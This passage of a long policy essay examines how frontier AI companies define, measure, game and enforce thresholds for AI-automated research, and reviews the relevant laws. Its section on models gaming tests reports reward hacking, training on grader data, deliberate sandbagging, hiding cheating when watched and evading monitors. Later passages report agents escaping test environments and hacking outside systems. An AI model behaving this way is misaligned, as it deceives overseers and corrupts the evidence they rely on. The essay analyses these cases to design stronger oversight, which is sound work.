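Stating the buffer in months would be better. For example, the company would have to act once it expects to reach the dangerous level within eight months. That requires a forecast, and forecasters did badly this year. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. A buffer based on either forecast would have been too short.

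### Checks before staff use a model

The day a model goes into internal use is a natural time for a check, since the effect delay starts then. Anthropic did its first review of this kind on Mythos Preview, taking 24 hours to make sure the model would not damage the company's systems. A day may be enough to catch obviously destructive behaviour, but it is too short to find out how much a model will speed up research.

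It also misses problems. Anthropic found some flaws in its safety processes only after staff had been using the model, and discovered late in testing that it had been at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities.

OpenAI wants some checks even earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate protections for each stage. OpenAI keeps models in sealed environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely once staff use them, and adds protections against public misuse at release.

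These checks mostly concern whether a model behaves safely. For a threshold on automated research, the company could add a few unpublished research problems to the review before internal use. A sudden improvement on these problems would be a warning months before any index could show one. Running and grading them might take a week or more, and a company in a race will be reluctant to keep its best model from its researchers for that long. Testers would also be working with an early version of the model, so a poor result might not hold for the finished one.

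### Reports on fixed dates

Reports on fixed dates cover internal models whether or not a release is coming. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applied this idea to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessing the risks from AI agents used inside the four companies between 16 February and 16 March. Mythos Preview entered internal use in the second week of that period, so a review with fixed dates could in principle have covered it six weeks before its announcement.

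The right interval is a compromise between speed and quality. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It said the extra time had produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That is reasonable when progress is steady. But suppose the pace of progress doubles, and a report takes a month to write after its evidence cut-off. Just before the next report appears, readers are relying on evidence that is seven months old, and AI has since made fourteen months of progress at the old pace. With a three-month interval, the evidence would be four months old and AI would have made eight months of progress.

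A company could shorten the interval between reports automatically as progress speeds up. The rule might be: "The company reports every six months, or within 30 days of an internal model scoring four points above the best one in its last report, whichever comes first." This would take a lot of work if every report were as long as Anthropic's latest, which is 186 pages, but a short update with the new scores and any changed conclusions would be enough between full reports.

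Outside evaluators who work inside the company could see problems without waiting for a report. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. They would monitor figures such as the share of research that AI performs. This could shorten both the detection and the decision delay, but only if the evaluators can raise an alarm.

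### When the company cannot rule it out

A company can also treat a threshold as crossed when it is unsure whether it has been, as Anthropic's 2025 policy did. How well this works for a pace threshold depends heavily on the period over which the company measures pace.

Suppose each check compares the latest score on the index from the example above with one from six, nine or twelve months earlier. The company counts as having crossed the threshold unless the 95% range of the result excludes a doubling. At the times below, the rule has a 50% chance of catching a sudden doubling.

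| Period measured | Time to catch a doubling | Progress meanwhile, at the old pace | False alarms when nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 months | 3.5 months | 21% of checks |
| 9 months | 4.8 months | 9.5 months | 1% of checks |
| 12 months | 7.8 months | 15.5 months | Under 0.1% of checks |

The six-month version is fast, but about one check in five would raise a false alarm. The twelve-month version would almost never raise one, but it is so slow that much of the benefit is lost. Nine months looks like a sensible choice here, though better measurements would allow a shorter period.

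The opposite rule, which counts the threshold as crossed only if the company's data prove at least a doubling, does far worse. If the pace exactly doubles and stays there, the whole 95% range will lie above two in only about one check in forty. The company could therefore run at double speed for years and truthfully report at each check that it had not established a doubling.

Anthropic's August report is a good test of the difference. Its private version called a doubling plausible. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was just below two, and Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Under the 2025 burden of proof, Anthropic would have had to treat the threshold as crossed on evidence from mid-July. It declared the crossing almost four months later, which is about eight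 months of progress at the earlier pace if the pace had doubled.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI has already accepted some of the delay such a rule would cause. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out Critical capabilities. A model with that name is now on sale, so the doubt delayed the release but did not prevent it.

### False alarms and late ones

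How much doubt should be enough depends on what the company has to do. Let p be the probability that it has crossed the threshold, F the cost of acting on a false alarm, and L the cost of acting too late. Acting is the better choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

p > F / (F + L).

Suppose acting late does 20 units of harm, an unnecessary outside review does one, and an unnecessary halt does ten. The company should then call in reviewers once the probability that action is needed reaches about 5%, and halt once it reaches about 33%. These numbers are invented, but with almost any plausible ones, a company should start minor, reversible measures long before it is sure they are needed. Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage report on Opus 4.6 was such a measure.

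F is hard to estimate for a halt because it depends on what competitors do. A company that stops alone may lose its lead and leave the world no safer. Repeated false alarms also do harm that doesn't show up in any single decision, because staff stop taking the alarms seriously and executives start looking for a weaker rule.

L is probably growing. Cotra writes that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year. The eleven-month delay in the earlier example would use up nearly all of that time.

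Making halts short and easy to reverse would lower F. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. It can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A threshold could similarly require a two-week pause as soon as the company cannot rule out a crossing, and a longer pause only if the evidence gathered in those two weeks supports it.

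## How the criteria can be gamed, and what limits it

A company that doubles its pace may face outside reviews, more security work or even a halt, while one that reaches 1.9 times its old pace may face no new requirements.

French firms respond strongly to a threshold in labour law. Many of the law's rules apply once a firm reaches 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found an unusual number of firms just below that limit between 1995 and 2007. They estimated that the rules cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour, which is small compared with halting an AI company's main project. Some of those firms may have had more employees than they reported. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier, writing for France's statistics office in 2010, found a much weaker cluster below the limit in payroll records than in tax returns.

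There are too few frontier AI companies for anyone to spot a cluster of them just below a threshold. But a reviewer can compare a company's account of its research with payroll, cloud invoices and other records the company keeps for other purposes.

A company can also gain by exaggerating its progress, because rapid self-improvement impresses investors and recruits, and governments listen to whoever seems to be ahead. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and when that month came the company announced that it had one. The claim may well be true, but a company with a public deadline has a reason to define "intern" loosely.

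In November, Anthropic told investors in a filing that its threshold had been met, but reported in its system card that its newest model did not meet it. Each finding suited its audience. A drafter can make the two incentives counteract each other by adding one sentence: "Anything the company tells investors about the speed of its research counts as evidence in the determination."

### Rewording a threshold, or reading past its words

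Anthropic's latest rewording of its threshold for automated research took effect on 8 July 2026, one week before the evidence cut-off for its August risk report. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it made five main changes that day, and four gave the company more room:

- The threshold became harder to cross.
- Only 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, had to receive the fully unredacted risk reports.
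- A report could describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication.
- Several outside reviewers could each read a different part of the report.

The fifth change required Anthropic to disclose redactions, which it already did. By contrast, an amendment in April had let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

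Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the procedure would allow it to change a threshold and then rule on a model later the same day.

A company can also leave a threshold's text unchanged but judge a model by what the company meant. The clearest example is Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, which used to apply to any model that could "significantly help" certain threat actors. In April Anthropic conceded that on "a very literal reading" Mythos Preview already gave such help, as did many other models, because they make people more productive in general. Anthropic ruled that the model had not crossed the threshold because the company had meant help closer to constant access to a world-leading expert. It wrote that it would probably revise the text.

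Under the new text of 26 May, a model meets the CB-2 threshold only if it can substitute for the scarce experts whose absence is the main obstacle. Anthropic called this a clarification and argued that its past reasons for clearing models would still hold. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, points out that Anthropic made this judgement unilaterally.

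The next major model made that claim harder to defend. In June Anthropic found that Mythos 5 fell short of the new threshold, though this was "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also found that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success". That sounds a lot like significant help, so the model seems to meet the old wording in substance, not just on a technicality. Anthropic restricted access to the model's advanced biology abilities anyway, so the finding reduced protection less than one might fear. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* agreed that a later model, Mythos 5.1, probably falls short as well, but considered this level of testing too shallow for stronger models.

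Companies can also interpret deadlines in their own favor. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the policy in force in early 2026 required Anthropic to discuss the risks of some internally used models within 30 days. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card 42 days after staff began using the model widely. The post adds that early access for a small group of customers might have counted as public deployment, which would have required the discussion immediately. Under the July text, the 30 days start when Anthropic *determines* that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, so a company could postpone the deadline by delaying that determination.

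### Choosing what to measure and how to count it

Anthropic says benchmark selection is the greatest uncertainty in its capability index, because another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It used the benchmarks its staff normally track. This is a sensible rule, but Anthropic acknowledged that it is still a selection.

A few innocent choices can give a company many analyses to pick from. For example, three breakpoints, three sets of benchmarks and two rules about unreleased models allow 18 analyses. If the company's pace has doubled but each analysis has a 20% chance of hiding this, the chance that at least one will hide it is 1 − 0.8^18, or 98%, assuming the analyses are independent. They share data, so the true figure is lower, but a company that wants a reassuring number can probably find one. Anthropic published the results for all three of its breakpoints,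 which is the right way to deal with this.

Leaving tasks out of a test can change what a score means, even when there is a good reason to do so. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes CoBench, which asks models to diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, which keeps the test useful. Its unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. If the full set were twice as large and Model 2 solved every problem in the easy half, it would score 81% on the full set, so the pass mark has to refer to one fixed set of problems.

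Survey follow-ups can be gamed in the same way when only some respondents are contacted, as in Anthropic's follow-up for Opus 4.6. A fair rule would be to follow up with everyone or no one, and to publish the original answers in either case.

A company could easily avoid a threshold by redefining its model generations, though none is known to have done so. Anthropic compares its current pace of progress with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations without much help from AI. Suppose its index rose by 2, 2, 4, 2, 3 and 2 points in six successive quarters. If a generation lasts two quarters, three generations cover the whole period and the pace is 10 points a year. If the company instead counts each quarterly model as a generation, it can choose the best three consecutive quarters, when the index rose 9 points, or 12 points a year. The pace that counts as a doubling then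 rises from 20 to 24 points a year without any change to the models.

A developer could game OpenAI's Critical level by releasing many small updates, so that none of them looks like the step from o1 to o3. Model names are a poor guide to how much has changed, because different names can refer to the same underlying model with different safeguards, as with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

Keeping a person nominally in charge to stay below a threshold is also a hypothetical tactic. Anthropic's ability test requires models that can "fully substitute" for all its researchers, so the company might stay below it by keeping a handful of people who approve whatever the models propose. Anthropic's reporting rules have a similar gap. They automatically cover internal models doing "large-scale, fully autonomous research", and research is arguably not fully autonomous if one person clicks "approve".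 Human control could also become nominal without anyone intending it. Mowshowitz infers from the August report that people no longer do most of Anthropic's internal code reviews.

### Following a competitor down

OpenAI and Anthropic both have clauses that make their duties depend on what other companies do. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in a risk area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must also judge that lowering them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other company. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 10 and a rival's rated 3, OpenAI could in principle go down to 4.

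These conditions are stricter than critics sometimes suggest, but they are poorly suited to automated research. A rival may use its best research model only internally, and outsiders could hardly confirm what safeguards it has. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether its evidence was rigorous enough.

Anthropic promises to delay when it is in the lead, but only if there is "clear evidence" of that lead, so it can carry on if it doesn't know how far ahead it is. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

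The policy has one check on this. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risks anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report, so the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot approve it alone.

### Correction or evasion

The companies reply that the early wording was poor and that they corrected it publicly. This reply has considerable merit. A weapons threshold that nearly every model meets is useless, and Anthropic publishes a log of its amendments. In 2024 Anthropic also volunteered that it had replaced the autonomy tests specified in its policy without amending the policy, and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. It argued that the replacement tests were better.

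Critics think this flexibility leaves nothing to rely on. A commenter in the thread *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic was only ever going to pause if its leaders thought it was a good idea, because otherwise they would change the policy. In an older thread, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic objected that the original policy set a 50% pass mark on certain autonomy tests and did not let the company overrule it by judgement. Someone who called the company "we" replied that staff had sometimes called such a score a "yellow line".

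Mowshowitz expects companies to change or ignore a threshold if crossing it seems harmless, but also to act on an obvious danger that technically falls short of the threshold. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise nobody would write strict ones. But he wants companies to need a much stronger justification for changes made in response to a pending event, and thinks they should accept some real disadvantages from following a rule even when it now looks silly to them.

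Four kinds of evidence would help to tell correction from evasion. The most direct is when staff first raised the problem. Evasion is much less likely if they did so before anyone had seen the new model's results. The second is the direction of the change, because honest corrections should sometimes make a threshold easier to cross. The third is whether the change alters the verdict on a model already in training, and the fourth is whether the company carries out the old duty anyway.

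Anthropic's record on these tests is mixed, though it looks more like bad drafting than evasion. The May and July changes solved real problems, but both made a threshold harder to cross shortly before Anthropic had to apply it. But Anthropic also added protections to Mythos 5 that the new text did not require, and in November it declared its research threshold met under the stricter July wording. The declaration is weaker evidence of good faith because it was also useful to Anthropic, which was about to sell shares.

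### When the model games the test

The model being tested can also distort the result. In research tests, Mythos Preview cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen in those tests before. In one task, it had to make a training program run faster. It moved the real work into a function that ran outside the timed section, so the timed section only looked up the answer. In a forecasting task, it trained on the grader's test data.

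Anthropic caught both because it automatically checks every transcript for cheating and other faults. People also checked every run that produced a top score. Only the automatic check could have caught a cheat that produced an average score.

These cheats raised scores, so they could make a company look closer to its threshold than it is. Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, would do the opposite and is more dangerous, because it can produce false evidence that a company is below its threshold. Suppose a model can do 60% of the tasks in a test but deliberately fails a quarter of those. It scores 45%, so a company that clears models scoring below 50% would wrongly clear it. On a capability index, the newest model would hide a speed-up if it held back more than earlier models did.

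There is no public evidence that a model has deliberately kept a company below its research threshold, but several components of such behaviour have appeared:

- An early version of Mythos Preview accidentally obtained an answer by a forbidden method. It then worked the problem out separately, and reasoned that its final answer shouldn't be too accurate.
- A version of Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on risky biology tasks. Anthropic thought this was too rare to affect its conclusions.
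- Asked to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misbehave, Claude improved the existing methods and silently avoided inventing new ones. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic found out three days later, when somebody read the notebook.

As an experiment, Anthropic also trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to chase rewards. It cheated significantly less when the test was labelled as a test for cheating. When it was told that somebody would check, it often tried to hide its cheating.

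Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly recognised laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls up. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the gap by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment. The equivalent check for AI is to compare a model's test scores with its success rate in ordinary work. If staff routinely see the model finish tasks that it fails in tests, the test result should not count.

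Reading the model's reasoning also helps, but less than it used to. Mowshowitz reports that in 5.1% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, the scoring process accidentally had access to the model's reasoning, which may teach a model to write reasoning that scores well. If testers can't overcome sandbagging, OpenAI's framework has a good fallback, which is to use a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do.

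Models increasingly help to prepare the evidence, too. Anthropic used Claude to find and summarise the examples it published of Mythos Preview's failures as a researcher. People checked the examples Claude chose, but this would not reveal any failures it had left out, which is another reason to grade randomly chosen sessions.

### Defences

| Route | Defence | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
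| Rewording | A notice period, and verdicts under both the old and new wording | The company can abandon the whole policy |
| Reading by intent | Publish the literal verdict first, then the reasons for departing from it | Readers get used to departures |
| Choosing measurements | Fix the analysis before the model exists | A fixed test goes out of date |
| Redefining generations | Measure progress over calendar months | The company can still time its models |
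| Nominal human control | Plant errors and count how many the approver catches | The approver learns to spot planted errors |
| Competitor clause | Independent confirmation, and an end date for any reduction | Rivals keep the evidence secret |
| Sandbagging | Compare tests with ordinary work | The model holds back in both |

Under a 90-day notice period, if Anthropic had first published its July 2026 change on 8 July, the change would have taken effect on 6 October, and the August report would have had to use the earlier wording. Amendments that make a threshold easier to cross could take effect at once, since nobody needs protection from them. For the weapons threshold, publishing verdicts under both the old and new text would have required Anthropic to explain in June why Mythos 5 did not "significantly help" anyone under the old text.

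Fixing the analysis in advance means writing down the benchmarks, breakpoint rule, survey questions and treatment of cheating before training ends. Anthropic moved away from tests written into its policy in 2024 because such tests can miss new risks or be too cautious. That is a fair objection to keeping the same test for years, but it applies less to fixing the method for one model at a time. A company can still add other analyses afterwards, as long as it also publishes the planned one.

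Planting errors in the research is a fairly quick way to test whether a human approver makes a difference to what gets approved. If 20 errors are planted and the approver misses them all, one can be 95% confident that the approver catches fewer than 14% of such errors, and it would be reasonable to treat the research as unsupervised.

Using several measures that are hard to falsify together also helps. A company that wanted to look slow would have to hold down its index scores, alter the records of who made each advance, and get its cloud supplier to change the invoices. If the company keeps the raw survey answers, transcripts and scores, an auditor can redo the analysis. The company could also give an outsider a digital fingerprint of each file on the day the file is created, which would expose later changes without revealing the contents.

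All of this is easier to enforce if staff can report problems safely. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, offers more than one recipient, promises protection from retaliation, and sends reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one board member. Since early 2026, staff have also been able to ask informally whether something might break the policy. OpenAI lets employees raise concerns about violations and request a summary of test results, subject to limits for sensitive material.

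These channels mostly lead back into the company, which also decides whether the public hears about a confirmed violation. Staff can't report a manipulated figure they have never seen, so it matters that the July change cut the guaranteed readership of Anthropic's unredacted reports to 200 people. A drafter could require that some of those readers come from outside the teams whose work a halt would stop.

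## Who decides, and what makes the decision binding

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. Outsiders can comment, usually after the decision, but neither company has promised to change its finding if they disagree. California and the European Union now expect the largest developers to write safety policies and follow them, but neither has set a threshold for the pace of AI research.

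### How the companies decide today

Anthropic normally publishes its determinations in its risk reports. Under its current policy, in-house experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence. The company usually also asks some trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve the report and decide what to do about development and release. They do not have to send the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust until they have made these decisions.

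Directors and trustees can object at that point, but the policy doesn't normally require their approval. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes the judgement calls about what the policy means, so one person can settle how to read an ambiguous clause and then help decide whether the company has met it.

The Trust gained some influence over outside reviews on 29 April 2026, when Anthropic amended the policy. It can now request a review of all or part of any risk report, and Anthropic must arrange it. Anthropic also needs the Trust's approval for the reviewers and must brief the Trust regularly on training, test results and safeguards. The power to request a review could matter soon, because Anthropic's November finding may not trigger the compulsory review, and the Trust could then ask for one itself. However, the review can be private, and the policy gives the Trust no power to overturn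 a finding.

Outside reviewers should receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The public would then get an outside opinion about five weeks after the decision. METR's review of the section on automated research in the August report appeared 83 days after the report. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the Trust do theirs, which would make it easier for a critical review to change something.

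The rules on who may review are fairly strict. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't have a close personal relationship with anyone at the company. Reviewers may criticise Anthropic's conduct in public as long as they don't disclose confidential information. About once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

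OpenAI starts with automated tests that have pass marks fixed in advance. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders from different departments. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, which might include trials by outside experts. It weighs all the evidence, so a test score alone doesn't determine its conclusion.

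The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and can act without consulting the group. OpenAI's board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's policy does not spell out an equivalent power, so OpenAI has the stronger formal check, but OpenAI's directors depend on the company's leadership for much of their information.

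OpenAI brings in outside evaluators if it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and if outside evaluation is "available and feasible". According to the GPT-5.5 system card, SecureBio and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model's biology capabilities. CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the company Irregular tested its hacking ability, and Apollo tested it for sandbagging. Nobody outside OpenAI evaluated self-improvement, the category with the least settled definitions. Critics reasonably objected that OpenAI was certifying itself. The lack of outside evaluation may be partly practical, since an outsider with access only to a model can learn a lot about its knowledge of viruses but very little about how fast OpenAI's research is moving.

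### What an outside judge needs to see

The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations. Evaluators use its checklist to show that they had a basic level of independence, access and transparency. According to Bodkin and colleagues, the standard covers access to AI systems, data and documentation, but does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. An evaluator could therefore meet AEF-1 and still be unable to establish whether AI has doubled a company's pace.

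Brundage and colleagues (2026) go further and define four levels of assurance, from AAL-1 (limited) to AAL-4 (very high). From AAL-2 upwards, auditors have deep access to a company for months. They examine its systems, security and how it makes decisions, and have the authority to interview staff about how things work in practice.

AAL-2 looks like the minimum for a pace threshold. The auditors should be in place continuously, like the embedded evaluators Anthropic plans, so that they already know the company's records when a difficult case arises.

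| What the judge has to settle | What the judge needs | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Are the company's models improving faster? | Access to every major internal model, with the date staff first used it | The strongest model may be one the company never releases |
| How much of the research does AI do? | Usage logs, and computing power broken down by purpose | Staff have to guess, and their guesses vary widely |
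| Did AI produce the main advances? | Experiment records, code histories and project documents | People may claim or give away too much credit |
| Do people still control the work? | Private interviews, and a random sample of work that people approved | A list of approvers doesn't show whether they read anything |

The judge should choose whom to interview and talk to them without a manager present. In Anthropic's staff survey, which METR criticized, some people changed their answers after the company contacted them. Interviews alone are also becoming less informative. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Someone who works like that can describe a project's goal but may not know how much of the result came from AI, so the judge would also need the project's logs.

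The company has to keep these records before anyone knows which ones will matter. A failed experiment from March might show that an agent had the crucial idea two months before a researcher took it up. If the company deletes records of failed runs after 30 days, nobody can check that. A threshold could require it to keep experiment records and usage logs for two years. Storing them would cost very little compared with running the experiments.

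Confidentiality is an obstacle because the same records contain a company's most valuable training methods. The Advanced AI Framework, a proposal for governments (Anthropic, June 2026), suggests a compromise. Evaluators would see the full risk report, use the company's most capable models and ask questions. They could not copy, keep or disclose confidential information, though they could otherwise publish what they liked. But evaluators who keep no copies can't recheck their work later, so the company would have to preserve exactly what they saw.

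I would be wary of a confidentiality agreement that let the company block publication of the verdict itself. The contract can prevent this with a clause such as, "The reviewer may always publish its finding, its estimate of the speed-up and the range of that estimate." Competitors would learn roughly how fast the company is moving, but not how it achieves that speed.

Anthropic also warns governments about "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, and that a common fund could pay the evaluators. But under its own policy, Anthropic still picks its reviewers and the Trust approves them.

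### The dispute over OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's policy had its hardest test so far in the summer of 2026, over cybersecurity. A model reaches the policy's Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

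In July, an unreleased OpenAI model got into outside systems during an internal security test. It exploited Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some outsiders claimed that OpenAI had already crossed the Critical line.

The wording left plenty of room for disagreement. One break-in does not establish that a model can attack "many" critical systems, so the claim depended mainly on the alternative definition. Applying that definition meant judging whether Hugging Face was a well-protected target, whether the method was new, and how much the testers had told the model to do. Only somebody with the full record of the test could judge the last point, and OpenAI had that record.

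On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in a different model, Astra, which it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. OpenAI added that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident and that the company had rated previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only as High. OpenAI therefore took precautions over Astra without conceding critics' claims about July.

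OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training. It also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI stressed that the changes were not simply a reaction to the incident. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

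OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described it as the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. By then the company had isolated the model more strictly during development, encrypted saved copies, and begun requiring an alignment test before staff could use a new model. It also monitored customers' use of the model with tools, looking for signs of misaligned behaviour.

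OpenAI deserves credit for acting without waiting for proof that Astra was Critical, and for telling the public within a day. An outside judge with a slow procedure might well have taken longer.

The way the restrictions ended is less reassuring. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a "Critical standard". In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Astra reached it while the update was still under way, and the framework lists detailed security controls only for the High level. OpenAI was therefore still working out which safeguards would be sufficient when it had to judge whether its own were. Its judgment may have been right, but nobody could check it against a standard written in advance.

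OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement imposes the same duty and lacks the same standard. A research threshold would be even harder to enforce, because the victim of a break-in can investigate and complain, whereas a company can double its pace of research without touching any outsider's systems. Employees will probably be the first to notice.

Astra will also make later determinations harder, because it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection when OpenAI told it to evade its monitors. OpenAI has mostly seen this when the model was instructed to do it, and found Astra better behaved overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a judge who relies on test scores and on reading the model's reasoning would want other evidence.

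A company that sets a research threshold should write the conditions for resuming work before any halt and let somebody else decide whether it has met them. The clause might read: "After a halt, development resumes when the outside reviewer confirms in writing that the safeguards listed in the appendix are working." The company could still propose different safeguards during the halt, but it would have to persuade the reviewer that they were at least as good.

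### What the law requires now

Most of the relevant law requires a company to write a safety policy and then comply with it. This approach suits a field that changes quickly, but much depends on which document counts as the policy.

| | Automated research | Internal use | Duty to follow own policy | Who enforces | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only if it creates a listed catastrophic risk | Yes, with confidential summaries to the state | Yes, for the framework published under the law | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
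| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California | Yes, as in California | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Self-improvement counts as a source of loss of control | Partly, with a disputed exemption for research | Signatories of the Code commit to it | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

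California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Each developer chooses its own thresholds and must explain how it reviews the risks before it uses a model extensively inside the company.

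The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The definition does not cover faster research, so a company that doubled its pace of research would not have to report that to the state, though it would have to report if it had assessed a risk that its research agents might escape its control.

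The company sends summaries of its assessments of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from public records law. Legislators removed an earlier requirement to publish such assessments and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Legislature left enforcement to the attorney general.

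Anthropic and OpenAI have both put their research thresholds outside the documents they wrote for SB 53. Anthropic's document for the law is its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Its doubling test is in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic describes as voluntary. OpenAI's document for the law is its Frontier Governance Framework, but its fivefold test is in the Preparedness Framework. If Anthropic broke its promise to delay when it is in the lead, it would apparently not break SB 53 unless the compliance framework contained the same promise.

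The ban on false statements may be more useful here. It prohibits a developer from making materially misleading statements, in any document, about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. An attorney general could argue that a company misled the public if it denied crossing a research threshold despite a doubling in its own figures. But the ban does not cover reasonable statements made in good faith, and the estimates are still too imprecise to show that a denial was unreasonable.

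New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days. A new specialist office in the state's Department of Financial Services receives the reports. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts three states with such laws and objects that none of the laws guarantees that a company's framework is any good.

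The EU's AI Act has heavier penalties. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and companies can sign a Code of Practice to show how they comply. The Code lists loss of control as one of those risks. OpenAI's framework for complying with the Code includes self-improvement as one way people could lose control of a model, but has no measure of research speed.

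OpenAI's framework applies to models it has released, and to internal ones only "in some cases". Every six months, OpenAI considers whether to update its risk assessment of its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A company whose releases are speeding up could use that exception increasingly often.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, wrote that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps this month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's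 research exemption covers such tests. The outcome will matter for automated research because a model that a company uses only for its own experiments is the most likely to fall under the exemption.

### What Washington has done and might do

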